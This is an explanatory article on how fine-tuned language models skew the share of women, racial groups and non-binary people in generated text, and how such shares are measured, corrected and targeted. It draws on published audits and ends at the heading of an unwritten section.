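# Correcting the under-representation of demographic groups in text from fine-tuned language models

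## What does it mean for a text model to under-represent a group?

A language model under-represents a group when members of that group appear in its text less often than they should. An evaluator can count how often they appear, but people who agree on the count can still disagree about how often they should appear, because that is a judgement. In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) trained a small model to write Wikipedia-style biographies, and only about 7% of the people it invented were women. The error can also run the other way. In *Who Gets Unmasked?*, Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) point out that stories from recent models often feature more women.

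### How a model comes to write what it writes

A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To generate text, software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the result. Because the draws are random, two runs from the same prompt usually produce different texts. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens, so a model defines a probability distribution over all the texts it could produce.

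Developers build such a model in stages. During pretraining, they adjust its parameters, the numbers inside it, until it predicts a very large body of text well. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller and narrower collection, such as biographies, which shifts the model's probabilities towards that collection. In preference tuning, people or another model judge which of two outputs is better, and training raises the probability of the preferred kind of output. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns to predict those judgements and then scores new outputs. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. In work on correcting shares, the base model is the model the correction starts from, which may already have gone through all of these stages.

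### Shares and distances

An evaluator who wants to measure how often a model writes about women needs a rule that returns 1 if a text features a woman and 0 if it does not. Such a rule is called a feature function. It can be a simple pronoun count or a trained classifier, and some feature functions return a score instead of 0 or 1. The group's share is the average of the 0-or-1 rule over all the model's outputs. *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints* (Smith, Diamant and Trippe, 2025) uses the same definition, in which the expected value of the 0-or-1 function is the probability that the model generates a member of the class. Evaluators estimate the share from a sample because they can't list every text a model might write. With 20,480 independent texts and a share near 7%, the standard error is about 0.2 percentage points.

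A group's share of a model's output is hard to interpret until the evaluator compares it with another distribution, such as the training data or a census. That distribution is called a comparator. The target share is the share that a developer or evaluator has decided the model should produce. Wikipedia is a natural comparator for a biography model, but an evaluator can use it without believing that its share of women is right.

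Changing a share also changes the model in other ways, and researchers usually measure the size of the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new distribution p and an old one q, this is the average of ln(p(x)/q(x)) over texts x drawn from p, measured in nats. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as p puts weight on texts that were improbable under q. Suppose a model's share of women goes from 7.4% to 50%, while the distribution of biographies within each group, women and everyone else, stays the same. The divergence is then 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.074) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.926), or about 0.65 nats. Swapping the two distributions gives about 0.43 nats, so KL divergence, unlike an ordinary distance, depends on the order.

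### The biography model

Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned the small version of GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters, on 700,000 Wikipedia biographies. They then generated 20,480 texts with the fine-tuned model and classified each one by the percentage of its pronouns that were female (she, her, hers, herself). By this measure, 7.4% of the texts were about women. They also used lists of job titles to sort the texts by profession. Sports accounted for 19.5% of the texts, business and politics for 10.9%, art for 10.0% and science for 1.5%. More than half matched none of the four lists.

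This 2020 experiment used a model that is tiny by present standards, and its shares don't indicate what a 2026 chat model writes. It is still useful because the data, the counting rule and the starting shares are all documented.

Under-representation is hard to see because it is a property of the whole collection of texts, so checking outputs one at a time will never reveal it. Nothing is wrong with any single biography of a male footballer, since Wikipedia has a great many male footballers and a model with a perfectly even split would write about them too. Even ten men in a row would prove little to a casual user. If 7.4% of the model's biographies are about women, a run of ten will include none 46% of the time. At a 50% share, that happens less than once in a thousand runs.

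Khalifa and colleagues distinguish two kinds of requirement. In their example, every text must be about sports, and half must mention a female character. The first requirement is a pointwise constraint, because each text either meets it or fails it. The second is a distributional constraint, which can only be met on average over all outputs. Most methods for steering language models at the time rewarded outputs individually, and such rewards cannot specify a proportion across outputs. Requiring a female character in every text would produce the opposite skew.

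### How often, and how

How often a group appears in text is separate from how it is portrayed, and Wikipedia has problems with both. *Women Through the Glass Ceiling* (2016) found that its biographies of women dwell more on family, gender and relationships than those of men. The biographies also tended to use abstract terms for positive aspects of men and negative aspects of women. If a model learned from these pages and was then adjusted so that half the people it wrote about were women, it could produce more biographies of women with the same slant.

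Vérine, Pinot and Le Bronnec (2026) proved in *Equalized Generative Treatment* that a model can match the right proportions exactly, and have a small overall divergence from its target, while one group's texts fit the target much worse than another's. In their toy example, with two equally common groups, the divergence was 0.02 for one group and 1.98 for the other. They then tested Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models on a set of Wikipedia biographies, about a quarter of them of women, and threw away samples until the proportions matched. The groups still differed clearly in how closely the generated texts resembled real ones and in how much of the real variety they covered. A close fit doesn't guarantee fair portrayal, though, because a model that faithfully copied Wikipedia's treatment of women would score well even if that treatment were unfair.

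### Where the skew comes from

Skewed training data is the obvious cause. Fine-tuning minimises the KL divergence from the training text to the model, and a model with zero divergence would reproduce every group's share of that text, including women's. English Wikipedia has far more biographies of men than of women. *First Women, Second Sex* (2015) counted 893,380 biographies with a recorded gender and found that 15.5% were about women. *Wikigender* (2022) put the figure at 16.58% of about 1.38 million articles, and *Survival of the Notable* (2024) reports 18.51%. The imbalance varies by occupation and period. Among the 100 most common occupations in *Wikigender*, men outnumber women in every one except modelling, where there are five women to each man. For people born in the 17th and 18th centuries, *Survival of the Notable* cites an estimate that women make up only 5% to 10% of biographies.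 Some of the imbalance reflects who had the chance to become famous, and some may reflect editors applying different standards to women.

A model may also amplify the skew in its data. The biography model's share of women, 7.4%, is about half of even the lowest Wikipedia figure, which looks like amplification, but the comparison is loose. Khalifa and colleagues did not report the share of women in the 700,000 biographies they trained on, and that share can differ a good deal between selections from Wikipedia. It was 25% in the set that Vérine and colleagues used. Khalifa and colleagues do give 18.58% for English Wikipedia as a whole, but they credit it to *First Women, Second Sex*, whose own figure is 15.5%. The methods also differ, since the Wikipedia counts use recorded gender and the model's share is based on pronouns in short generated passages. Fine-tuning does not always have this effect,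 either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that it can leave a model either less varied or more varied than its data, depending on the model and the dataset, so each model needs to be tested for amplification.

The way software draws tokens can add further skew. Most systems have a temperature setting, T. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they sum to one (*Improving Diversity in Language Models*, 2025). Setting T to 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while lower values shift probability from less likely tokens to more likely ones. For example, if the next word of a story must be "he" or "she" and the model gives "she" 40%, that falls to 31% at T = 0.5 and 16% at T = 0.25. At the limit of zero, known as greedy decoding, "she" never appears. *SPAGBias* (2026), which tests whether models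 link particular places with men or with women, describes this effect in one chat model, where low temperature turned near-equal probabilities for the two answers into a wide gap.

Truncation has a similar effect. Under the common top-p rule with p = 0.9, software keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 90% and discards the rest. Wherever "he" alone has a probability of at least 90%, the software never picks "she". Khalifa and colleagues used this setting when they measured their 7.4%, so some of the shortfall may come from the sampler rather than the model.

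The effect of temperature varies in practice. Most of the models in *SPAGBias* hardly responded to it. Che and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B, a chat model from Alibaba, write stories about people in 60 occupations. Women were the protagonists in 78.6% of stories at T = 1 and 81.7% under greedy decoding. The change is small, perhaps because gains in some occupations cancel losses in others. It favours women because they were already the majority, and low temperature favours the most likely option.

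Sampling skews representation far more in diffusion language models, a newer design that starts with a blank text and fills in words over several steps, in no fixed order. The sampler also decides which words to fill in first, and a common rule is to start with the most probable ones. Che and colleagues tested one such model, LLaDA. It gave a 66% probability to the manager in a story being a woman, but the default sampler wrote a woman in 21% of stories.

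Preference tuning narrows outputs by amplifying majority preferences among raters, whether or not those preferences concern gender. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives the optimal policy under RLHF when there are two possible outputs and raters disagree about them. Each output's probability is proportional to its probability before tuning multiplied by p^(1/β), where p is the fraction of raters who prefer it. The constant β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point, and typical values make the exponent 10 or even 100. Suppose a biography of a man and one of a woman start out equally likely, and 55% of raters prefer the man's. With an exponent of 10, the tuned model writes the man's 88% of the time. With an exponent of 100, it writes the man's virtually every time. If 55% preferred the woman's biography, the skew would be just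 as large in her favour.

Training may not reach that optimum in practice, and the evidence on whether RLHF reduces variety is mixed. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites an earlier comparison in which RLHF reduced the variety of summaries but made no meaningful difference to variety in following instructions. Even so, ordinary DPO is a poor tool for keeping a group at a stated share, because its training objective has the same optimum.

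### Training on a model's own text

Generated text now ends up in the training data for later models, and rare content disappears first. If a group appears in one text in a thousand, a batch of 1,000 generated texts has a 37% chance of omitting it, in which case the next model can't learn about the group from that batch. Researchers call this progressive loss of improbable content "model collapse".

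Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested whether gender bias grows along with it. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 human-written biographies, with equal numbers from each of 28 professions. In each of five further rounds, the model wrote a new set of biographies and training continued on that set. In the "seeded" version, the model completed real biographies from their first 30 tokens. In the "few-shot" version, it wrote whole biographies after seeing three real ones. Recursive runs kept training the same model from round to round, while iterative runs went back to an earlier starting point each time. A control run trained the model repeatedly on the human text alone.

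Their main measure is an equal-opportunity gap. The model reads a real biography and picks the person's profession from two options, such as nurse and physician. For each profession, the researchers subtract the accuracy on women's biographies from the accuracy on men's, then take the root mean square of the 28 differences, in percentage points. They also report a likelihood gap, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to men's and women's biographies. A negative value means men's biographies are less likely.

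| Training run | Equal-opportunity gap, start to end | Likelihood gap, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| Human text only | 13.18 to 12.57 | −0.093 to −0.103 |
| Recursive, seeded | 13.18 to 19.38 | −0.093 to −0.106 |
| Recursive, few-shot | 13.18 to 13.45 | −0.093 to −0.106 |
| Iterative, seeded | 13.18 to 17.92 | −0.093 to −0.094 |
| Iterative, few-shot | 13.18 to 18.90 | −0.093 to −0.095 |

The equal-opportunity gap is the stronger evidence. It rose in the first round of every synthetic run, while in the control it always stayed below its starting value. In the recursive seeded run, the gap widened even as perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error on the training text, improved from 16.07 to 10.55. A developer who tracked only perplexity would have thought the model was improving. The difference for nurses grew from 9 to 43 points in favour of women's biographies, and the difference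 for attorneys grew from 21 to 49 points in favour of men's. The gap did not always keep rising, however. In the recursive few-shot run, it peaked at 18.82 in the second round and finished almost where it began, but by then the model's accuracy at the task had dropped from 80% to 72%.

The likelihood gap is much weaker evidence. It changed nearly as much in the control as in the recursive runs, which suggests that the cause is repeated training in general rather than synthetic text. One profession, modelling, also accounts for more than three quarters of the initial average and for most of the later change in the recursive seeded run.

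Both measures come from biographies that people wrote, so they describe how the model handles those texts, not what share of its subjects are men or women when it writes freely. A model may be worse at predicting the words in men's biographies and still write about men nine times out of ten. The seeded runs could hardly have measured this share either, because the opening 30 tokens of a real biography often already contain "he" or "she". Proskurina and colleagues show that training on generated text can strengthen the tie between gender and occupation, but we can't tell from their design whether it also makes women rarer.

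### Who is affected

Women in biographies are the most studied case because pronouns make them easy to count and Wikipedia provides a baseline for comparison. The same mechanisms apply to race, religion and age, and they most affect groups with few examples in the data, such as non-binary people. *Wikigender* found nine gender categories among Wikipedia's biographies, but it left out people in categories other than male or female, who made up less than 1% of entries. The pronoun rule behind the 7.4% figure cannot be used to count non-binary people.

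A model trained on few examples of a group also handles that group badly when a prompt calls for it. Che and colleagues gave LLaDA prompts that stated a person's pronouns. When the prompt gave "xe", an average of 95% of the third-person pronouns in the continuations were wrong. No choice of sampler fixed this, because the error was already in the model's probabilities.

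## How is a group's share of the output measured?

To measure how often a model writes about a group, an evaluator runs a fixed set of prompts many times, labels each output with the group it features, and compares the counts with a benchmark. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) audited ten chat models this way in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*. Their prompts asked for the opening of a story whose main character had a given occupation, and did not mention gender. They ran the request 75 times for each of 106 occupations, which produced 7,950 stories per model. They inferred each character's gender from the name, then compared the totals with US labour statistics and with people's ratings of how male or female each occupation seems.

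Each output should come from a fresh conversation. If earlier stories are in the context, the model may balance later ones against them, and the count is then a poor guide to what a user who asks for one story will get. In *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025), Claude, using the paper's bias-reduction method, wrote exactly 12 stories about women and 12 about men for 21 of 25 occupations. If each story had independently had an equal chance of being about a woman or a man, only about four of the 25 occupations would be expected to split 12–12, so the stories were almost certainly not independent.

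### Putting a number on the gap

Suppose a model writes 100 stories about doctors, of which 30 feature a woman, 69 a man and one a non-binary person. Suppose the comparator is 49% women, 49% men and 2% non-binary people. Evaluators summarise the gap between the output and the comparator in several ways.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Representation ratio | Model's share ÷ comparator's share, for each group | Women 0.61, men 1.41, non-binary people 0.50 |
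| Mean absolute error | Average size of the differences | (0.19 + 0.20 + 0.01) ÷ 3 = 0.133 |
| Total variation distance | Half the sum of the differences, ignoring sign | (0.19 + 0.20 + 0.01) ÷ 2 = 0.20 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | Average KL divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint | (0.0214 + 0.0204) ÷ 2 = 0.021 nats |

*Laissez-Faire Harms* (Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, 2024) used the representation ratio, which is easy to read but unstable for rare groups. The ratio of 0.50 for non-binary people comes from a single story, and one more would have raised it to about 1. Total variation distance also has a direct interpretation, which here is that 20 of the 100 stories would have to change group for the model to match the comparator. Jensen–Shannon divergence has no such direct interpretation, but it never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, whereas KL divergence is infinite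 in one direction if the model never writes about a group that the comparator includes. Evaluators often average the absolute error over prompts or occupations instead of over groups, so a reader has to check which average a paper reports.

Only the ratio shows the direction of a model's error. A model that wrote about 69 women and 30 men would get the same score on the other three measures. Chen and colleagues therefore subtracted the comparator's share of men from the model's in each occupation and reported the signed average. Against the labour statistics, this average was between −0.14 and −0.29 for all ten models, which means they wrote about too few men. A signed average can hide errors, because an excess of men in one occupation cancels a shortage in another.

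A group's overall share can also hide differences between occupations. If a model writes about equal numbers of nurses and electricians, and makes every nurse a woman and every electrician a man, women's overall share is 50%. Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, found that several models come close to this. They had four models write more than 1.5 million short profiles of workers in 41 US occupations, and measured the share of profiles in each occupation that had the more common gender. In the median occupation, that share was 100% for DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium, 99% for GPT-4 and 89% for Gemini 2.5.

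One widely copied measure is the "demographic representation" score from *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large benchmark known as HELM. It counts words from a list for each group and takes the total variation distance between the groups' shares of those words and an even split. In the paper's example, four sentences contain five male words and two female ones, so the score is 0.5 × (|2/7 − 0.5| + |5/7 − 0.5|), or 0.214. The worst possible score is 0.5 with two groups and 0.67 with three. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) divides by this maximum so that scores always run from 0 to 1.

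HELM's score has some drawbacks as a measure of share. It counts words, so one long story full of "he" outweighs several short ones about women. If a writer specifies "male nurse" but calls a woman simply "nurse", the score counts only the man. The score for race uses lists of White, Hispanic and Asian surnames but none for Black people, so it cannot detect their absence. The default comparator is an even split, but the definition works with any other. The software package *FairLangProc* (2025) still includes the measure.

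### Deciding who a text is about

Pronouns are the simplest evidence of gender in English, but when a story has several characters, coreference resolution software is needed to work out which pronoun refers to whom. Chen and colleagues inferred gender from names instead, partly because some of their stories were in the first person and never called the main character "he" or "she". They checked 3,000 stories by hand and found the name-based labels 98.77% accurate. They left out names that people of both sexes use about equally.

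A name usually gives only a probability of a person's race. Shieh and colleagues looked up characters' first names in the Florida voter records of 27.4 million people, who had stated their own race, and divided each character among racial groups in the proportions found for that name. About 75% of the people named Sarah were White, so each fictional Sarah added 0.75 to the White count and the rest to other groups. The voter records had no separate categories for Middle Eastern or Pacific Islander people, so the researchers estimated probabilities for those groups from Wikipedia's entries by country.

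Van der Linden and colleagues avoided labelling mistakes by asking the models to fill in a form with fields for gender and ethnicity. However, a model may choose differently when it fills in a form than when it writes a story.

Some texts need a labeller that can use context, such as a trained classifier or another language model. Shieh and colleagues fine-tuned ChatGPT 3.5 on 150 hand-labelled examples to extract names and gender references, because untuned models did poorly on non-binary characters. Word lists don't work in Spanish, because every noun has a grammatical gender whether or not it refers to a person. Derner, Sansalvador de la Fuente and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias*, gave Spanish sentences to GPT models and asked which nouns and pronouns referred to people, and which of those were masculine. The ratio of masculine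 to feminine references was between 4:1 and 6:1 in four collections of text, and between 1:1 and 3.5:1 in their English translations. Part of the difference comes from the researchers' decision, which they defended, to count masculine plurals such as "doctores" as male even though these can refer to mixed groups.

Many texts don't reveal a group, and how an evaluator treats them can greatly change the result. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, had six models complete 23,800 very short stories about talking animals. The animal was "he" in 40.6% of the stories and "she" in 2.2%. In the other 57.2%, the model wrote "it" or repeated the animal's name. Female characters made up 2.2% of all stories but 5.0% of those that gave a gender. The choice matters more for individual models. The open model OLMo 3 had female characters in 3.2% of all its stories, compared with 1.8% for GPT-5.1,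 but among stories that gave a gender the figures were 22% and 3%. Publishing all three percentages (male, female and no gender given) is safest, because readers can then calculate the share either way.

### Correcting for the labeller's mistakes

Even an accurate labeller can badly misstate the share of a rare group. Sensitivity is the fraction of texts about women that the labeller marks as about women, and specificity is the fraction of other texts that it marks as not about women. Suppose women's true share is 7.4%, as in the biography model's output, and the labeller has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.97. It correctly marks 0.95 × 7.4%, or 7.0%, of all texts as about women, and wrongly marks another 0.03 × 92.6%, or 2.8%. The measured share is 9.8%, about a third too high.

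The labeller misses some women and wrongly counts some other people as women. These mistakes cancel out only when the true share of women is 37.5%. Above that level, the labeller misses more women than it wrongly adds, so a true share of 50% would be measured as 49%. If a developer raised the true share from 7.4% to 50%, the measured share would rise by 39 percentage points instead of 43.

An evaluator who knows both error rates can undo the bias. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

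corrected share = (measured share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that gives (0.098 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.97 − 1), which is 7.4%. In practice the evaluator has to estimate the two error rates by having people label a sample of texts, and this adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected share as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

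where p is the measured share among n outputs, θ is the corrected share, q₁ is the sensitivity, q₀ is the specificity, and people have labelled m₁ texts about women and m₀ others.

With 20,480 outputs and a hand-labelled sample of 200 texts about women and 200 about other people, the 95% interval is about 2.4 percentage points either side of 7.4%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 200 texts about other people, because they are used to estimate how often the labeller mistakenly classifies a text as being about women. Hand-labelling 40 texts about women and 360 about other people would take the same effort and narrow the interval to 1.9 points either side. Lee and colleagues describe a procedure for choosing the split after labelling a small pilot sample.

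In a check of 200 stories, a fifth of those that Finkley and colleagues' software had labelled feminine were something else. If the same was true of all 513 stories they counted as feminine, the real share of female animals was closer to 1.7% than to 2.2%.

The formula remains valid when the share changes, as long as the error rates stay the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that they can differ between the models being judged. He had language models judge whether other models' exam answers were right, and compared the judgments with the answer key. The denominator of the formula, which would be 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was 0.38 when one judge marked Qwen 2.5's biology answers and 0.09 when it marked Gemma 3's. Using a single pair of error rates for both models led to the confident but wrong conclusion that the less accurate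 model was better.

This is a danger when testing a method for changing a group's share. For example, a developer might retrain the biography model and leave women's share at 7.4%, but the new texts might mention more wives and daughters, which would lower the labeller's specificity from 0.97 to 0.90. The measured share would then rise to 16.3%. Applying the formula with the old error rates would give a corrected share of 14.4%, so the retraining would appear to have nearly doubled women's share when the share had not changed. To prevent this, people need to label a fresh sample of texts from the retrained model.

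### Sampling noise

Even with perfect labels, a model that matches its target exactly will seem to miss it, because its share is estimated from a limited number of draws. If a model's true share of women is 50%, the count in 100 draws will be off by about four on average, so the expected absolute error is 0.04. Averaging over more prompts doesn't remove this error, because absolute errors can't cancel. More draws per prompt reduce it slowly, to about 0.013 with 1,000 draws and 0.004 with 10,000. With the 75 draws per occupation that Chen and colleagues used, it would be about 0.046. An evaluator can simulate a model that matches the target exactly, score it with the same number of draws, and report that score next to the real model's.

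Sampling more outputs from each prompt makes the estimate of a group's share more precise only for the prompts in the audit. A thousand stories from one prompt about a doctor provide almost no evidence about the group's share in stories about lawyers, or even in stories about doctors from a differently worded prompt.

### What audits have found

Shieh and colleagues carried out an early large audit in late 2023. They collected 500,000 short texts by running 100 prompts 1,000 times each on five models: ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. The prompts described everyday scenes in US classrooms, workplaces and relationships. In half of them the characters had equal status, and in the other half one had higher status, as when a star student mentors a struggling one.

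With the equal prompts, women appeared slightly more often than in the US census, with a median ratio of 1.07, while non-binary characters appeared about a tenth as often as in the census. White characters made up between 71% and 84% of the total, depending on the model and setting, and every other racial group was under-represented. The median ratios for these groups ranged from 0.22 for Middle Eastern and North African characters to 0.66 for Pacific Islanders, both in workplace stories. Even 0.66 overstates how well the models represented Pacific Islanders. The models used almost no name with more than a 24% chance of belonging to a Pacific Islander, so the figure is mostly the sum of small probabilities from names that usually belong to people of other groups.

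The counts differed greatly between the equal and unequal prompts. In classroom stories, a character called Maria appeared 550 times under the equal prompts. Under the unequal prompts, she was the star student 364 times and the struggling student 13,580 times. An evaluator who pooled all the prompts would have found many Latina characters without seeing that Maria appeared mostly as the struggling student.

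In stories about work, newer models write about women more often than men. Chen and colleagues found that women were typically 65% to more than 80% of main characters. At least 80% of the characters were women in 35 of the 106 occupations, and at least 80% were men in only five. GPT-2 XL, from 2019, wrote about men in 82% of its stories. Chen and colleagues suggest that later training on human examples and preferences caused the change. That is plausible, but GPT-2 XL also differs from GPT-4o in size and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. Despite the change, the ranking of occupations from most female to most male still matched people's stereotypes more closely than it matched the actual workforce in all ten models.

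The excess of women is sometimes small. In *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations*, the overall difference between women and men was about 2%, although occupations with too many women were more common than those with too many men. Differences by ethnicity were above 10%.

Van der Linden and colleagues show which occupations have the greatest excess of women. Women are 23% of US chefs but were between 59% and 100% of the chefs in the four models' profiles. In Gemini's profiles, women were 85% of software developers and 78% of engineers, against 20% and 15% of the real workforce. Truck drivers, construction workers and electricians were even more likely to be men in the profiles than in reality. In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, the majority gender was the opposite of the real one, and 20 of those 27 had too many women.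 It is less clear whether women are over-represented overall. The paper's simple average has them slightly over-represented, while its pooled regression puts them 6.1 points too low in a typical occupation. A single summary figure can show either result when most occupations are nearly all women or all men.

By race, the same profiles had too few White workers (by 31 percentage points on average) and Black workers (by 9), and too many Hispanic workers (by 17) and Asian workers (by 12). The shortage of White workers seems to contradict Shieh and colleagues, who found too many White characters. This audit used newer models and a different method, but the benchmark may also explain part of the difference. US labour statistics record Hispanic ethnicity separately from race, so they count a White Hispanic worker in both categories, while the models nearly always gave a person just one label. Both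 audits found too few Black people.

Outside the workplace, male characters are still more common. In *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025) collected 148,082 children's stories from five models and counted gendered words and names from a list of 14,255. When the prompt asked only for a simple story, four of the models used more male than female references, while the smallest, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, was close to even. The researchers then added personality traits that psychologists have linked to stereotypes of men or women, such as aggressiveness or empathy. Adding one trait at random made stories from the four models that had leaned male more balanced on average, and traits associated with women had the strongest effect.

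The animal stories were even more lopsided, and more than half of the female animals in the models' stories were cats. Finkley and colleagues compared the models with 1,327 people who had completed almost the same story, 13.4% of whom made the animal female. People saw only a version set at a river, and the models made the animal female in 2.8% of their stories for that version, so the gap is closer to fivefold than to the sixfold gap the paper reports. The volunteers were readers of a data journalism site and may not be typical.

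Three of these audits included GPT-4o, and their results differed widely. In stories about occupations, its share of men averaged 19 percentage points below the labour statistics. In simple children's stories, 72% of its gendered references were male. In animal stories, 40.2% of its characters were male and 2.8% were female. Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers have worked on stories about people's jobs, which attract public attention, and have overlooked animal stories. Nobody has tested this explanation. The newest models in these audits date from late 2025, and later ones may behave differently.

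Some groups are nearly absent in every setting. Fewer than 1% of van der Linden and colleagues' profiles had more than one racial label, and Shieh and colleagues found almost no distinctly Indigenous or Pacific Islander names. Non-binary characters made up less than 0.5% of Shieh and colleagues' stories for every model except ChatGPT 3.5, and in the animal stories the models almost never used "they" for a single character. US labour statistics also have no category for non-binary workers, so van der Linden and colleagues had to leave them out of the comparison.

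## What share should a model aim for?

*Who Should Be Generated?* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) asked six leading language models to create a chief executive in the United States, 30 times each. Depending on the model, 77% to 100% of the characters were women. Women are 33.0% of US chief executives and 49.8% of US residents, so the models wrote about too many women whether the target is their share of the job, their share of the population or an equal split. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because a model that chose women half the time would reach 77% in only about one in 400 sets of 30 characters.

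A developer who wants to correct the excess still has to decide where to stop. At some shares, the direction of the error depends on the comparator. If women were 40% of the chief executives in a model's text, they would be over-represented compared with the chief executive workforce and under-represented compared with the population.

### The current workforce

The case for matching the workforce is that a model should describe the world as it is. Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025), in *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions*, accept either an equal split or a real-world distribution as the target, depending on the application, and fine-tune models towards each. They argue that a model that departs from reality can mislead its users, and that equal shares would be wrong for some healthcare tools because predisposition to illness varies with age and gender.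 Labour statistics also give a separate figure for each occupation, so a developer doesn't have to invent one.

Zheng and colleagues object that the workforce results from schooling, hiring, promotion and discrimination, and that workforce statistics can't show which of these were fair. An accurate count of real chief executives also doesn't explain why fictional ones should match it, since a story can portray the job correctly whatever the character's gender. They would accept the workforce as the target for a labour-market simulation or a historical reconstruction, where the purpose is to match it.

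They also measured how much the choice between population and workforce comparators matters for gender, using US stories about doctors, nurses, engineers, teachers, chief executives and cleaners. Their score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, scaled to run from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. Switching from the population to the workforce raised each model's average score by only 0.03 to 0.06, but scores for individual occupations rose or fell by 0.14 to 0.17 on average. If a model makes every nurse and every engineer a woman, for example, the switch lowers its nursing score and raises its engineering score, and the two changes largely cancel in the average.

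### The resident population

Zheng and colleagues favour population shares as the target for general-purpose stories. A prompt for a story about a doctor in Brazil asks for an invented member of Brazilian society. If everyone who lives in Brazil has an equal claim to appear as the doctor, each group's target is its share of the population, whatever the occupation.

The starting point is an acknowledged assumption. The words "in Brazil" specify where the character works, but not whom the character should represent. Residents include children and retired people, and someone could reasonably argue for counting only residents who are qualified to be doctors. Some prompts also name no place. The biography model writes about people from many countries and centuries, so no single census can supply its target.

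Matching the population also leaves very small groups almost invisible. Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders are 0.19% of US residents, so a model that matched the census would write about one of them in roughly one story out of 500.

### Equal categories

Giving each group an equal share requires no statistics, does not carry past discrimination into new text, and makes small groups far more visible. For women and men in the United States, it also sets almost the same target as matching their shares of the population.

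The main objection to the equal-category rule is that the target depends on which categories the evaluator uses. With two genders, the target for women is 50%. If the evaluator adds a non-binary category, the target falls to 33%, although the population has not changed. The problem is worse for race and ethnicity, because countries use different categories. The table applies the rule to three censuses that Zheng and colleagues used.

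| Census | Number of categories | Asian categories | Equal-category target for Asian people | Their share of residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 8 | 1 | 12.5% | 5.9% |
| England and Wales | 5 | 1 | 20% | 9.3% |
| Canada | 13 | 6 | 46% | 16.4% |

The Canadian figures include South Asian, Chinese, Filipino, Southeast Asian, Korean and Japanese people, but not the separate West Asian category. If the US census split its Asian category into the same six groups, the equal-category target for Asian people would rise from 12.5% to 46%, and every other group's target would fall to 7.7%. Their population target would stay at 5.9%, because the six new groups' shares add up to the old category's share.

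Giving every category an equal share also gives individuals very unequal weight. With the existing US categories, Pacific Islanders and White people would each appear in 12.5% of stories, so each Pacific Islander would count about 300 times as much as each White resident. A supporter of equal shares can reply that readers of fiction notice groups rather than each group's fraction of the population, but then has to explain why these groups are the right ones.

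### A minimum level of visibility

A softer option is to set a minimum share for each group, which stops any group from disappearing without fixing the exact shares. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, gives reasons for keeping rare groups visible: unusual cases often carry the most information, and many groups are rare in written records because of past exclusion. In one experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote love stories about a nurse. It made the nurse a woman by default, and sometimes did so even after an opening that mentioned "his partner".

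However, a rule such as "at least 2% for every group" does not fully define a target, because it leaves open which groups give up share. Three US census categories are below 2%: American Indians and Alaska Natives, Pacific Islanders, and people of "some other race". Raising each to 2% would increase their combined share from 1.4% to 6%, taking 4.6 points from other groups. The White share would fall from 57.8% to 55.1% if all the larger groups gave up share in proportion to their size, or to 53.2% if only the White share shrank. The target also depends on how finely groups are divided, because each new category is guaranteed another 2%.

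Some people would go further and over-represent groups that have suffered exclusion. Zheng and colleagues do not oppose this, but they point out that its supporters must say which groups should gain, by how much and why. A group's size is not a reliable sign of whether it is disadvantaged. Counts alone also can't show whether such a policy is working as intended. If a group makes up 10% of the population and 30% of the characters, the excess may be a deliberate remedy or an accident of training.

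### No target

A developer can also decline to choose a target, because no invented character is factually wrong, the prompt did not ask for a particular gender, and people disagree about the right mix. An evaluator can still report each group's share and list the groups that never appear. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026), which studies how to steer generative models towards a chosen mix, takes an intermediate position. A user or a language model picks the target, and the evaluator reports the target and how closely the outputs matched it, without claiming that the target was correct.

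If developers set no target, the model will still produce some share for each group, but nobody has to defend it. Asking only for "more diversity" does not avoid choosing a target. Entropy, a common measure of diversity, is highest when all categories have equal shares, so a developer who maximises it has chosen equal shares as the target.

### Justifying the choice

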